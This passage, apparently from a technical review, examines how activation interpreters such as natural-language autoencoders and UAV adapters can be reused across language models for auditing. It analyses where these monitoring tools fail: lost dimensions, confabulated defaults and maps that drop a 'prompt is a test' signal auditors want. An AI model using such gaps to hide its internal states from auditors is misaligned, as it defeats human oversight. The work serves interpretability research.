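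The researchers also want shared vectors for the same text to be close together, which neither reconstruction loss requires directly. They add a contrastive loss, which treats matching as a multiple-choice question. In a batch of $B=4{,}096$ texts, it takes model $m$'s shared vector for one text and asks which of model $n$'s vectors comes from that text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nce}}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(z_m(x_i),z_n(x_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp\big(\cos(z_m(x_i),z_n(x_j))/\tau\big)}$$

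The loss is low when the right text is much closer than all the others. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.07, so even a small difference in cosine similarity changes the loss a lot. The full objective averages the contrastive loss over both directions and all pairs of models, and gives it a tenth of the weight of each reconstruction loss.

### Adding a model from unlabeled text

After 12,000 training steps, the researchers freeze the shared networks and all the existing adapters. To add a model $u$, they run it and the four source models on the same unlabeled text. They average the source models' shared vectors into a consensus $c(x)$ and train only the new model's two matrices:

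$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}^{u}+\mathbb{E}_x\lVert z_u(x)-c(x)\rVert^2$$

The first term keeps the round trip accurate, and the second places the new model's vectors where the source models' vectors are. Since nothing else changes, adding a model can't break a tool that already works. The new part is also linear, so most of the objection to flexible maps doesn't apply.

The new model's decoder trains only on vectors from its own encoder. It can decode another model's vectors only to the extent that they lie in the same regions of the space as its own encoder's vectors.

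The researchers added OLMo-2-7B this way. On held-out text from the same corpus, the right match came first at least 99.6% of the time in every direction between OLMo and the other models. They also tested 3,600 texts from nine datasets not used in training, on subjects such as refusal, maths and toxicity. The right text came first 61% to 69% of the time and was in the top ten 80% to 83% of the time. The source models scored only somewhat higher, probably because each dataset contains many similar texts.

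Adding a model takes little data. OLMo's retrieval score was about 89% with 3,000 matched positions and 99.6% with 10,000, and it didn't improve much with 30,000 or 100,000. The corpus averages 12 matched positions per document, so 10,000 positions amount to about 830 documents.

Reconstruction needed slightly more data than retrieval to level off. OLMo's round-trip FVE, measured after normalization, was −0.550 with 3,000 positions, 0.696 with 10,000 and 0.734 with 100,000. The 3,000-position run also used smaller batches, so the lack of data may not fully explain its low FVE. Still, that run shows that retrieval can pick out the right text nearly nine times in ten even when reconstruction is worse than guessing the mean.

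The researchers attached ten more checkpoints, ranging from 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters, and all of them reached at least 99.9% on retrieval. All ten come from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM or Falcon families, which already had members among the source models. To test whether new families can be attached, the researchers rebuilt the shared space without one of Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 or Falcon3, then attached the missing model. Retrieval was again at least 99.9% each time.

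### What a narrow shared space loses

Translating OLMo's activations into the shared space and back loses about a quarter of the normalized variance, compared with 1% or 2% for the source models. The researchers suspect this is because OLMo's activations have 4,096 entries and the shared vectors have only 3,072. They don't attribute the loss to width alone, since the models also differ in family and architecture.

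A simple calculation suggests that width is nearly the whole explanation. Just before a decoder reverses the normalization, it multiplies a 3,072-dimensional vector by a matrix, so its outputs can't vary in more than 3,072 independent directions, however good the rest of the interface is. After whitening, all directions have roughly equal variance, so the best possible FVE for a model of width $d$ is about $3{,}072/d$.

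| Model | Width | Approximate ceiling | Measured FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-10B | 3,072 | 1.00 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.86 | 0.833 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 0.75 | 0.734 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.75 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.75 | 0.731 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 0.60 | 0.591 |

Every model scores within a few points of its ceiling. Falcon3-10B is larger than most of the others but no wider than the shared space, and it loses very little.

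The limit also applies to the receiving model. Qwen2.5-7B is 512 entries wider than the shared space, so one seventh of its directions never vary in the activations that an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B receives through the interface. For a model as wide as Llama-3.3-70B, with 8,192 entries, the ceiling would be 0.375. A wider shared space would raise the ceiling, but the researchers would have to retrain the whole interface and reconnect every model.

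The missing directions may matter less than their number suggests. Replacing OLMo's activation with its round-trip version raised the next-token loss by only 0.043 nats, so OLMo predicted ordinary text nearly as well as before. But this test would not detect the loss of something that rarely affects ordinary text, which may be what an auditor is looking for.

### One NLA reading five other models

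*One Adapter Pair per Model* then used the interface with a real interpreter, the released NLA for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA's model card, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting point for the verbalizer, and the researchers connected that same checkpoint to the frozen interface using 100,000 matched positions. They changed nothing in the NLA. For an activation $h_m$ from another model, the description is

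$$\hat t_m=AV\big(D_{\text{Qwen2.5}}(E_m(h_m))\big)$$

They scored these routed descriptions in two ways. For the first, they had the NLA describe Qwen2.5's own activations on texts from the nine datasets. They trained a simple classifier on 60 texts per dataset to predict a text's dataset from the words of its description. They then applied the classifier, without retraining it, to descriptions of each model's activations on 50 other texts per dataset. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

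For the second score, the NLA's reconstructor turned each description back into an activation, and the researchers measured its cosine similarity to Qwen2.5's real activation on the same text. As a control, they also compared the reconstructed activation with Qwen2.5's activation on a different text.

| Source of the activation | Classification accuracy | Cosine, same text | Cosine, different text | Retention |
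|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (native) | 95.3% | 0.866 | 0.328 | 100% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 94.4% | 0.824 | 0.329 | 92.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.1% | 0.827 | 0.326 | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.2% | 0.820 | 0.328 | 91.6% |
| Falcon3-3B | 88.2% | 0.820 | 0.327 | 91.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 84.9% | 0.848 | 0.331 | 96.1% |

Retention puts the cosine on a scale where the wrong text counts as 0% and the native NLA as 100%. For Llama it is

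$$\frac{0.827-0.326}{0.866-0.328}=\frac{0.501}{0.538}=93.1\%$$

Subtracting the control is sensible because even unrelated texts have a cosine of about 0.33. Llama's retention is 93% by this measure, but the result looks worse under the NLA's own training loss, the squared distance $2-2\cos\theta$. This is 0.346 for Llama's descriptions and 0.268 for the native ones, a 29% higher reconstruction error.

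Rescaled scores of this kind can make a large error look small when the zero point is a very bad baseline. The researchers also trained one SAE for the whole shared space. Replacing Llama's activation with this SAE's reconstruction raised the next-token loss by 0.268 nats, three times as much as with an SAE trained on Llama alone. They report this as 96.2% of the utility retained, because 0% on their scale means replacing the activation with zeros, which raises the loss by 4.8 nats. *SharedSAE* (2026), a separate attempt to build one SAE for several models, reports a similar contrast. Decoding one model's features with another model's decoder worsened a rescaled measure of next-token loss by only about 0.015, but roughly doubled the output's divergence from the model's normal output.

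Even so, the routed descriptions clearly depend on the input. They identify the dataset far more often than chance, and their reconstructions are much closer to the right activation than to a wrong one. The descriptions are also about as easy to classify as native ones, at least for SmolLM2. The NLA achieved this without ever having received an activation from any of these models.

However, these scores are a fairly weak test. A classifier trained on the original texts got only 79.6% right, less than with any of the descriptions. The descriptions can't contain more information about the text than the text does, so the NLA must be making the datasets easier to tell apart by describing them in a more uniform vocabulary. A high cosine may not require much detail either. Denamganaï cites a study by Anurin in which one model's reconstructor could use descriptions from another model's verbalizer,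 but lost 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Anurin concluded that the released NLAs mostly summarise their input. Since both scores compare the routed descriptions with Qwen2.5's descriptions or activations, neither tests whether a description is true of the new model.

Qwen3 did no better than the models from other developers, although it belongs to the same product line as Qwen2.5. Its accuracy was in the middle and its cosine similarity tied for the lowest. With 450 test texts, accuracies near 90% have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the gap between Qwen3 and Llama could easily be chance, while the gap between SmolLM2 and Falcon3 is probably real. The newest model in a family therefore isn't necessarily the easiest to connect to the family's old interpreter.

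In one of the paper's examples, four models processed the same medical text, and the NLA described all four activations as health journalism about cancer with expert commentary. The native description also mentioned prevention trials, while Llama's mentioned ageing and a landmark study, SmolLM2's mentioned imaging and treatment for prostate cancer, and OLMo's mentioned a debate about diet. This NLA gets most details wrong even for its own model, so the differences an auditor sees here could just as easily be four confabulations about one text as differences in what the models represent.

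The experiment lacks two comparisons that would help explain the losses. The first is a direct ridge map from each model to Qwen2.5's layer 20, which would show whether the shared space is any better than a pairwise map for someone with one interpreter and one new model. The second is to map Qwen2.5's own activations into the shared space and back before the NLA reads them. Any drop there would come from the interface, not from differences between the models.

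### A failure that the average hides

OLMo has the lowest classification accuracy in the table but the highest cosine of the five routed models. Its accuracy is so low because of the sentiment dataset, which consists of sentences from film reviews. The classifier recognised only 3 of OLMo's 50 descriptions of these texts (6%), compared with at least 86% on each of the other eight datasets.

Without the sentiment texts, OLMo's accuracy would be 94.8%, the same as the native NLA's on the other eight datasets. Its overall accuracy is 84.9% because the interface fails almost always on the sentiment texts, not because it is slightly worse on every dataset. The cosine did not reveal this failure.

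An activation goes through several steps before it becomes a classified description, so researchers can look for the fault by testing the signal after each step, starting with the shared space. The researchers had trained another nine-way classifier directly on the source models' shared vectors, and it classified 95.4% of OLMo's 900 test texts correctly. Even if all 41 mistakes had been on the 100 sentiment texts, the classifier would still have recognised 59 of those. A separate probe distinguished positive from negative reviews in OLMo's shared vectors with an AUROC of 0.968. OLMo's encoder had therefore preserved the sentiment information.

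The NLA can also describe film reviews. The classifier recognised all of the native descriptions of sentiment texts and 92% to 98% of those routed from the four source models. The routed descriptions went through the same Qwen2.5 decoder, so neither the decoder nor the verbalizer has a general problem with sentiment. The paper concludes that the failure occurs during decoding or verbalization, but the failure must also depend on something particular to OLMo's shared vectors.

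Part of the reason may be that OLMo and Qwen2.5 joined the interface after the original training, in which cross-reconstruction tested each source model's encoder with the other source models' decoders. OLMo's encoder only learned to produce vectors near the consensus, and Qwen2.5's decoder only learned to decode vectors from Qwen2.5. No training step compared an activation translated from OLMo to Qwen2.5 with a real Qwen2.5 activation. A probe uses only a few directions of the shared space, so small errors in OLMo's vectors along the other directions wouldn't affect it, but the decoder could turn them into an activation that the NLA misreads. However, these errors would have to affect film reviews and almost nothing else, so this is at best a partial explanation.

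Alternatively, the descriptions may have been correct and the classifier may have miscategorized them. The classifier uses only words and pairs of words, so if the descriptions of OLMo's activations used a different phrase for a film review than the native descriptions did, it could have put them in the wrong category.

Two quick checks would narrow down the cause. Reading the 47 misclassified descriptions would show whether they mention films or opinions. Running a probe on the decoded activations just before they enter the NLA would show whether the information survived decoding. If it did, the problem is in how the verbalizer responds to these activations. If it didn't, the decoder needs more training, perhaps on vectors from OLMo.

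A second loss does not show up in the averages but may matter more to an auditor. On the refusal dataset, the classifier recognised 96% of the native descriptions but only 74% to 88% of those from the four source models, even though most of them did well overall. Anyone adding a model should therefore compute scores separately for each property they plan to audit. If a score drops, they should look for that property first in the new model's own activations, then in the shared space, the decoded activations and the text of the descriptions, in that order.

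## Training a new input adapter for a frozen interpreter

The interfaces described so far all produce a vector that resembles one of the original model's activations. Researchers can instead train an adapter that turns the new model's activations directly into soft tokens, which the interpreter takes as input in place of word embeddings. Soft tokens don't have to match the embedding of any word. Researchers train the adapter on text rather than on another model's activations, so they don't need to pair activations from the two models.

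The main system of this kind is UAV, from *Universal Activation Verbalizer*. Researchers can train it either by reusing an existing interpreter or by producing a new one for every model. Most of the published results come from the second method.

### From one activation to an answer

In UAV's default setup, the new model is Llama-3.1-8B and the interpreter is built on Qwen3-4B. The adapter receives a single activation from Llama's layer 27 (of 32), a vector with 4,096 entries. A linear map turns it into eight context vectors of 2,560 entries each, the width of Qwen's embeddings. The adapter also has 64 learned query vectors, which are the same for every input. These queries attend to the eight context vectors in two attention blocks, which output the 64 soft tokens. The soft tokens replace 64 placeholders in the interpreter's prompt, and a question follows them.

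The training texts have at most 64 tokens, so there is room for about one soft token per input word. The number of soft tokens doesn't seem to matter much. With a simpler type of adapter, 8 worked as well as 64, and 128 worked slightly worse.

In stage one, the adapter learns to make the interpreter reproduce the text that the new model had read. If $t_1,\dots,t_k$ are the tokens of that text and $z$ stands for the 64 soft tokens, the loss is

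$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p\,(t_j\mid z,\,t_{<j})$$

The interpreter predicts each token from the soft tokens and the correct earlier tokens. Its weights stay fixed, so the loss can fall only if the adapter puts more information about the text into the soft tokens. This in effect deliberately trains the adapter in text inversion. Omitting this training made the final answers worse.

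In stage two, the interpreter learns to answer questions. The loss has the same form, with a question $x$ added to the input and the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ of the right answer as the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\log p\,(y_j\mid z,\,x,\,y_{<j})$$

The researchers now train the adapter together with a LoRA on the interpreter.

Another language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the questions and answers from the texts. For Wikipedia passages, the questions covered single facts, such as a person's profession. They had to use "this person" or "this place" instead of the name, and could not quote four or more consecutive words of the passage. For news, tweets, film reviews, scientific abstracts and chatbot requests, the model wrote a one-sentence gist and up to three questions on topics such as the main event or the speaker's attitude.

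### What each way of training reuses

Under full training, researchers repeat both stages for every new model. Each interpreter starts from the same Qwen3-4B but gets its own LoRA, so researchers are building new interpreters on a common base rather than reusing an existing interpreter.

Adapter-only transfer reuses an interpreter. Researchers fully train the interpreter on one model, then freeze its base weights and LoRA. For the next model, they train only a new input adapter, starting from random weights.

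Stage one needs unlabeled text (UAV used about 469,000 passages), and stage two needs question-answer pairs (UAV used about 950,000). Transfer probably needs those pairs too, though the only evidence is that the researchers trained the new adapter for at most ten epochs (passes through the data), which is their limit for stage two but not stage one. The pairs describe the texts and not the model, so a team can write them once and reuse them for every new model. This is still far more data than the roughly 10,000 unlabeled positions that the Universal Activation Bus needed to attach a model.

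Transfer also leaves most of the training to be redone. The new adapter has about 241 million parameters, nearly twice the 132 million in the LoRA that transfer reuses. Each adapter works for only one layer of one model.

### How much transfer loses

The researchers tested UAV on 1,500 questions about texts outside its training data, and compared its answers with reference answers in two ways. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words the two answers share. BERTScore compares the words' representations in a language model, so a paraphrase can score well. Unrelated text can score below 0. In the table, self-reading means the interpreter is built on the same model whose activations it reads.

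| Model being read | Training | Interpreter's base | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adapter-only transfer | Qwen3-4B | 0.257 | 0.346 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full, self-reading | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B | Adapter-only transfer | Qwen3-4B | 0.260 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-4B | Full, self-reading | Qwen3-4B | 0.254 | 0.344 |

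For Llama, transfer did a little worse than full training, which did a little worse than self-reading. An activation oracle built specifically for Llama scored 0.273 and 0.362 on the same questions, not far above the transferred interpreter. Patchscopes, which involves no training, scored 0.071 and −0.147.

For Qwen3-4B, transfer matched full training. This was a fairly easy case, since the frozen interpreter was built on Qwen3-4B itself and only its LoRA came from work on Llama. The comparison also favoured transfer, because the fully trained interpreter came from an older recipe with a LoRA of 33 million parameters, a quarter the size of the one transferred from Llama.

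The Llama comparison probably has the opposite problem. The LoRA transferred to Llama was trained on Qwen3-4B, apparently in that same older run, so the fully trained interpreter had the larger LoRA. The larger LoRA did better in both comparisons, and other runs suggest that size could explain much of the gap. Three fully trained interpreters for Llama with the smaller LoRA had BERTScores of 0.351 to 0.357, compared with 0.369 for the larger one, although they differed in other settings too. Freezing the interpreter may therefore lower the score by less than the 0.023 in the table, but nobody has tested this with LoRAs of equal size.

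The loss also depends on the type of question. The next table gives ROUGE-L and BERTScore for Llama's activations.

| Questions about | Transfer | Full training | Self-reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in Wikipedia passages | 0.240 / 0.381 | 0.265 / 0.402 | 0.295 / 0.421 |
| News, reviews and tweets | 0.277 / 0.321 | 0.289 / 0.353 | 0.286 / 0.356 |
| Abstracts, chatbot requests and other free-form text | 0.266 / 0.308 | 0.270 / 0.319 | 0.264 / 0.317 |

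With full training, switching the interpreter's base from Llama to Qwen lowered the scores on facts and hardly changed the others. Transfer lowered the scores on facts further, and lowered BERTScore on news, reviews and tweets by about as much.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* calls the last row "gist" and explains the pattern by saying that facts need a more precise match between the models than topics do. That explanation is plausible, but the row is weak evidence for it. Judging by the scores for individual datasets, the row covers every question about three free-form sources, and only about a quarter of those questions ask for the gist.

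### What it costs

The published cost comparison is between a 12-billion-parameter model interpreting its own activations and a 4-billion-parameter interpreter reading the larger model's activations. Both interpreters were fully trained, so the comparison doesn't involve transfer.

| | Stage one, GPU-hours per epoch | Stage two, GPU-hours per epoch | Best validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B model reading itself | 7.1 | 26.5 | 1.600 |
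| 4B interpreter reading the 12B model | 2.7 | 11.6 | 1.659 |

The smaller interpreter used less than half the compute but had a slightly higher loss. The researchers had to run the large model over the texts only once, then trained on its stored activations.

Freezing the LoRA probably saves little more computation, because the error signal still has to pass back through the whole interpreter to reach the adapter, and that accounts for most of the computation.

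For a model of moderate size, training a new activation oracle may take less compute than training a UAV adapter. Karvonen and colleagues needed about 10 hours on one H100 to train the oracle that reads Qwen3-8B, which covers three layers. One epoch of both UAV stages takes 14.3 GPU-hours on what appear to be slower A100s, and training can run for up to 16 epochs of stage one and 10 of stage two. UAV makes more sense for very large models, because the interpreter stays small however large the new model is. The largest model in the UAV experiments has 34 billion parameters.

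### Answers that come from the question

An interpreter can learn what answers usually look like and score well without using the activation. The researchers tested for this by removing or breaking parts of the system:

- The base interpreter with no adapter and no LoRA did badly, especially on facts.
- Soft tokens from a random, untrained adapter didn't help it.
- An adapter with only stage-one training helped modestly.
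- The trained LoRA without any soft tokens did much better than the base interpreter on classification-style questions, but stayed far behind the full system on facts and gist.
- One version learned from mismatched pairs, in which the answer belonged to a different text from the activation. Such a version can learn the style of the answers but not how to read an activation. The researchers don't discuss its result.

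The LoRA-only result matters most for reuse. This version received only the question, so its improvement on classification came from learning which kinds of answers are likely. The full system's advantage on facts and gist must come from the activation. A good classification score for a new model is therefore weak evidence that its adapter works.

The news, reviews and tweets also hardly distinguished UAV from an activation oracle, although UAV recovered far more on facts. On Qwen3-4B's activations, the two had almost the same BERTScore on news, reviews and tweets (0.315 for UAV and 0.319 for the oracle), but on facts UAV scored 0.374 and the oracle 0.158.

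For example, one question asked what significant decision the European Union had made regarding Turkey. UAV correctly answered that the EU had decided to open formal talks, and its ROUGE-L of 0.8 was one of the best scores among the published examples. But anyone who remembers the news could have guessed that answer from the question, and the rules against giving away the answer applied only to the Wikipedia questions.

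When UAV fails to read the activation, its output is still fluent. For a text about Kim Kardashian's favourite magazine covers, it described someone watching the film *Paper Towns* for the second time. Its output was almost the same for a text about college football in Michigan. An auditor who saw only one of these outputs might mistake it for a specific finding.

The interpreter's own knowledge can also mislead. One text described Strom Thurmond easily winning a Democratic primary in 1960. When asked about this person's political affiliation, UAV answered "Republican", which was wrong for the text, though Thurmond joined the Republicans four years later. The activation may have conveyed who he was, and the interpreter may have added the party he is best known for. It may equally have guessed wrong between two parties.

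Larger interpreters make this problem harder to rule out. When interpreters built on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters read the same Llama activations, BERTScore rose with size from 0.323 to 0.388, and the extra size helped more with facts than with classification. A larger interpreter may use the soft tokens better, but it also stores more facts and can produce better guesses.

A frozen interpreter is also limited to the kinds of questions in its training. One trained only on classification and gist had a BERTScore of 0.143 on facts. Further training on facts raised this to 0.366 but lowered its score on the original tasks from 0.314 to 0.195. Training on all the tasks together avoided this loss. If an auditor needs a new kind of question, someone has to retrain the shared LoRA on the old and new questions together. The adapters already fitted to the old LoRA might then need refitting.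 None of UAV's tests covers hidden instructions, secrets or anything else an auditor would look for.

### Right topic, wrong details

ROUGE-L and BERTScore reward shared words even when the answer is false. For example, UAV described a report about Syria moving its troops within Lebanon as one about Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp. This description has the wrong actor and event but uses much of the same vocabulary.

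The researchers therefore had two language models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, judge 50 answers of each type against the source text. Each judge gave separate scores from 0 to 5 for the topic and the details. The table gives the share of answers that scored at least 3, meaning the text at least partly supports them. The ranges show the difference between the two judges' results.

| Type of question | Topic | Details |
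|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 64–70% | 24–30% |
| Comprehension | 40–54% | 24–26% |
| Gist | 8–16% | 4–6% |

The ROUGE-L and BERTScore values published with these answers match the run in which Qwen3-4B reads its own activations, so the answers come from that run. No one has published such judgments for UAV reading a different model. The details in its answers would probably be no better in that case, since factual accuracy fell most when a Qwen interpreter read Llama's activations.

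The gist scores are very low, which is surprising if topics are easier to recover than facts, but the wording of the questions may explain it. "Who directed this work?" implies that the text is about a film or a play, so even a wrong answer will be roughly on topic. To answer "What is the main idea of this text?", the interpreter has to get the topic from the activation. That makes the gist score the best available measure of how well UAV recovers a topic without help from the question. However, the score is imprecise because it is based on 50 answers, and this run did not use UAV's best recipe.

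### Adapters that mostly supply a general prompt

The *Paper Towns* answers suggest that a trained interpreter has default answers that it gives when the activation isn't informative. A study of much simpler adapters shows where such defaults can come from. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, left a language model completely unchanged and trained an adapter to help it describe its own activations. Their simplest useful version is

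$$f(h)=\alpha h+b$$

The adapter multiplies the activation by a single number $\alpha$ and adds a learned bias vector $b$. For Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,097 parameters, compared with UAV's 241 million. The interpreter's prompt is a question about the meaning of one word, and the adapter's output replaces that word's embedding.

Training requires vectors with known descriptions. Pepper and colleagues used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that already had labels. They also made vectors for about 50,000 Wikipedia topics by recording the activation for "Tell me about" followed by the topic and subtracting the average over all topics.

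The bias $b$ accounts for about 85% of the total improvement, although it is the same for every input. On labeled SAE features, training $\alpha$ alone lowered the loss from 4.83 to 4.54. Adding $b$ lowered it to 1.79, and the best of the more complex adapters reached 1.62.

Pepper and colleagues tested what the bias contributes by giving the adapter a vector of zeros, so that only $b$ reached the model. With an adapter trained on Wikipedia topics, Llama-3.1-8B described the Russian composer of the opera *Eugene Onegin*. Qwen-2.5-14B, with its own adapter, described the 1976 Ebola outbreak in Zaire. Both descriptions were specific and plausible, even though the input contained nothing to describe.

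In another test, they trained an adapter on labels written in capital letters. When they scaled the input vector down, the descriptions were all in capitals but often inaccurate. When they scaled it up, the capitals disappeared, and accuracy eventually fell again. The best descriptions came from intermediate scales. The adapter's bias seems to determine what kind of answer the model gives, while the activation supplies the content.

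The activation is still essential. The simple adapter let Llama identify the right topic among about 50,000 in 79% of cases, compared with 1% without training. A constant vector can't distinguish one topic from another, so the topic must have come from the input. The adapters also worked on ordinary activations. Asked where the author of *The Republic* was born, Llama answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. On 500 such questions, the trained adapter's descriptions named the unmentioned intermediate answer at least once for 91%, compared with 56% for the untrained method. But this required sampling descriptions at every layer and at many positions. Even where both methods succeeded, only about 4% of the trained adapter's descriptions contained the right name, so an auditor who didn't already know the answer would have trouble picking it out.

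One adapter can also serve many layers. Pepper and colleagues trained one on SAE features from all 32 layers of Llama and compared it with 32 adapters trained on one layer each. To test each feature's description, they had the model write a text that fit it and checked whether the text activated the feature. The shared adapter succeeded for 65.7% of features and the separate ones for 64.7%. This may be because directions keep much of their meaning from layer to layer or, as Pepper and colleagues suggest, because the bias acts as a general prompt that is useful whatever layer the activation comes from. Either way, UAV's separate adapter for every layer may be unnecessary.

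These results don't extend directly to a new model, because each model in the study interprets only its own activations. Multiplying by one number can't change a vector's width, so connecting models of different widths requires at least a full matrix. The added flexibility can make an adapter generalize less well. A full matrix trained on Wikipedia topics identified 94% of held-out topics, better than the simple adapter. On one set of SAE features, however, its descriptions succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 39% for the simple adapter and 30% with no training.

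UAV's adapter is far more flexible than a full matrix, and its test questions come from the same 15 sources as its training questions, so its scores could overstate how well it would read activations from other kinds of text. Before relying on such an adapter, researchers should test it on a kind of text it wasn't trained on, and run the interpreter on a zero vector and on activations from unrelated texts. If the interpreter gives the same answer for all of them, that answer is probably a default.

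### Why UAV can read Gemma and Yi

UAV appears to work on model families that failed the linear compatibility screen in *One Adapter Pair per Model*. The screen rejected Gemma-3-4B and Yi-1.5-6B. With a Qwen3-4B interpreter, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports the following scores:

| Model being read | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.266 | 0.354 |
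| Gemma-3-12B | 0.269 | 0.355 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.299 | 0.377 |

Yi had the best scores, and the Gemma models were close to Llama. For Gemma-3-4B, the Qwen interpreter did about as well as one built on Gemma-3-4B itself.

These results appear to come from full training, because the Llama scores are identical to the full-training scores and not to the transfer scores. The LoRA could therefore adjust to Gemma and Yi. There are no published results for a frozen interpreter reading either family.

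The screen also needs a linear relationship between Gemma's activations and Llama's, while UAV only needs Gemma's activations to contain information about the text in a form that its adapter can learn to extract. UAV could therefore read two models that arrange their activations in completely unrelated ways. Because its adapter is nonlinear, it could also use a relationship that a linear map would miss.

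Alternatively, the screen may have rejected Gemma and Yi only because a tokenization error had paired the wrong activations. UAV never pairs activations from two models, so such an error would not affect it. Its success is consistent with an error but doesn't show that one occurred.

The tests differ in difficulty too. The screen requires a prediction to single out one text among thousands. UAV's score is an average similarity to reference answers, and an interpreter can get part of that score from the question alone. The LoRA-only version has no published scores for Gemma or Yi, so it isn't clear how much of those two models' results depends on the activations.

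The models and layers don't match either. The Yi model that UAV reads is more than five times as large as the one that failed the screen. The screen used activations from halfway through each model, while UAV's default layer for Llama is five sixths of the way up. Of the models the screen rejected, UAV has read only Gemma-3-4B at the same size.

Gemma-3-4B would therefore be the best model for settling the question. Researchers could record its activations at one layer, train a linear and a nonlinear adapter for the same frozen interpreter, and compare both with the LoRA-only baseline on gist questions. If the linear adapter worked, the screen's rejection would be weak evidence about whether Gemma can share an interpreter. If only the nonlinear one worked, Gemma's activations would contain the information in a form that linear adapters can't convert for the interpreter. If neither beat the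 baseline, UAV's success with Gemma would depend on retraining the interpreter.

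## What the interface must preserve

An interface can predict the original model's activations very well and still be useless for auditing the new model. Training rewards the interface only for matching the original model's activation on the same text, and keeping information that only the new model represents can't improve that match.

### What the best map keeps

Let $g$ be the map from the new model's activation to a prediction of the original's. Its average squared error splits into two parts:

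$$\mathbb{E}\lVert g(h_{\text{new}})-h_{\text{orig}}\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\big\lVert g(h_{\text{new}})-\mathbb{E}[h_{\text{orig}}\mid h_{\text{new}}]\big\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\big\lVert h_{\text{orig}}-\mathbb{E}[h_{\text{orig}}\mid h_{\text{new}}]\big\rVert^2$$

The second part doesn't depend on $g$. The first part is zero when $g$ outputs the conditional mean, the average of the original model's activations over all the texts that give the new model the same activation. A linear map may not match this mean exactly, but training pushes it as close as a linear map can get.

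Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The original model's activation is $(s,q)$, where $s$ represents how medical a text is and $q$ represents how cautious an answer should be. The new model's activation is $(s,p)$, where $p$ represents how likely the prompt is to be a test. All three quantities have mean 0 and are uncorrelated, with variance 0.95 for $s$ and 0.05 for each of $p$ and $q$.

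The best linear map outputs $(s,0)$. It copies $s$ and predicts the mean of $q$, which is 0, because neither $s$ nor $p$ helps to predict $q$. The only error is the variance of $q$, which is 0.05 out of a total of 1, so the FVE is 0.95. The FVE is this high even though the map discards $p$, the information an auditor would most want. It would be the same if $p$ were a hundred times larger, because the formula includes only the original model's variance.

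Keeping $p$ would lower the score. A map that copied the new model's activation unchanged would output $(s,p)$, with an error of $0.05+0.05=0.10$ and an FVE of 0.90. The interpreter would also misread $p$ as caution, because it learned that the second number represents caution.

Now suppose $q=0.2s$, so the original model represents more need for caution the more medical the text is. The best map outputs $(s,0.2s)$, and the FVE is exactly 1. The interpreter then reports that the model is planning a cautious answer. This is true of the original model, but the new model never represented a need for caution.

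A more flexible map can make this worse. A model's activation depends only on its input text, so if the new model's activation identifies that text, a flexible enough map could output the original model's activation exactly. The FVE would then be 1, and every routed explanation would match the native one, regardless of what the new model represented. Real interfaces are far from this limit, but a rising FVE may mean that the routed explanations describe the original model more closely.

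### When the new model's own content gets through

The example assumes that $p$ has a direction of its own, but a model may represent a trait with a direction that it also uses for ordinary text. For example, a model with a fixation on submarines may have the "submarine" direction active even when the text is about something else. Let the new model's activation be the single number $s+p$ and the original's be $s$, with the same variances as before. The best map now multiplies its input by

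$$\frac{\text{var}(s)}{\text{var}(s)+\text{var}(p)}=\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.05}=0.95$$

So 95% of $p$ survives, in a direction the interpreter can read. The FVE is again 0.95, so the same score is compatible with $p$ disappearing completely and with $p$ surviving almost intact.

An affine map loses any trait that is equally strong on every text, because it effectively subtracts the new model's mean activation, which includes the trait, and adds the original model's mean. If researchers have a version of the new model from before it acquired the suspected trait, they can avoid this loss by fitting the map on that version.

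So a lot depends on whether what an auditor is looking for uses directions that both models share. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for features that the models don't share. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two models at once. It normally favours shared features, because these reduce the error for both models, so they reserved part of the list for each model alone.

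To check that a reserved feature was exclusive to one model, they fitted a separate linear map between the two models by least squares. They passed the feature's direction through this map and added the result to the other model's activations. A language model then judged whether the two models' behaviour had changed in the same way.

Researchers found a feature in Qwen3-8B that controls how closely the model follows the Chinese government's positions, and one in Llama-3.1-8B for American exceptionalism. Both had the highest possible exclusivity score, with strong effects in their own model and almost none in the other. The researchers also found a feature they had not known to look for, which controls GPT-OSS-20B's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Auditors would want to know about all three, but the linear map failed to carry their effects.

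These are selected examples, and most of the features in the reserved parts didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken also point out that a feature can be exclusive to one model even when both models have the concept. Llama may well represent the Chinese government's positions without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

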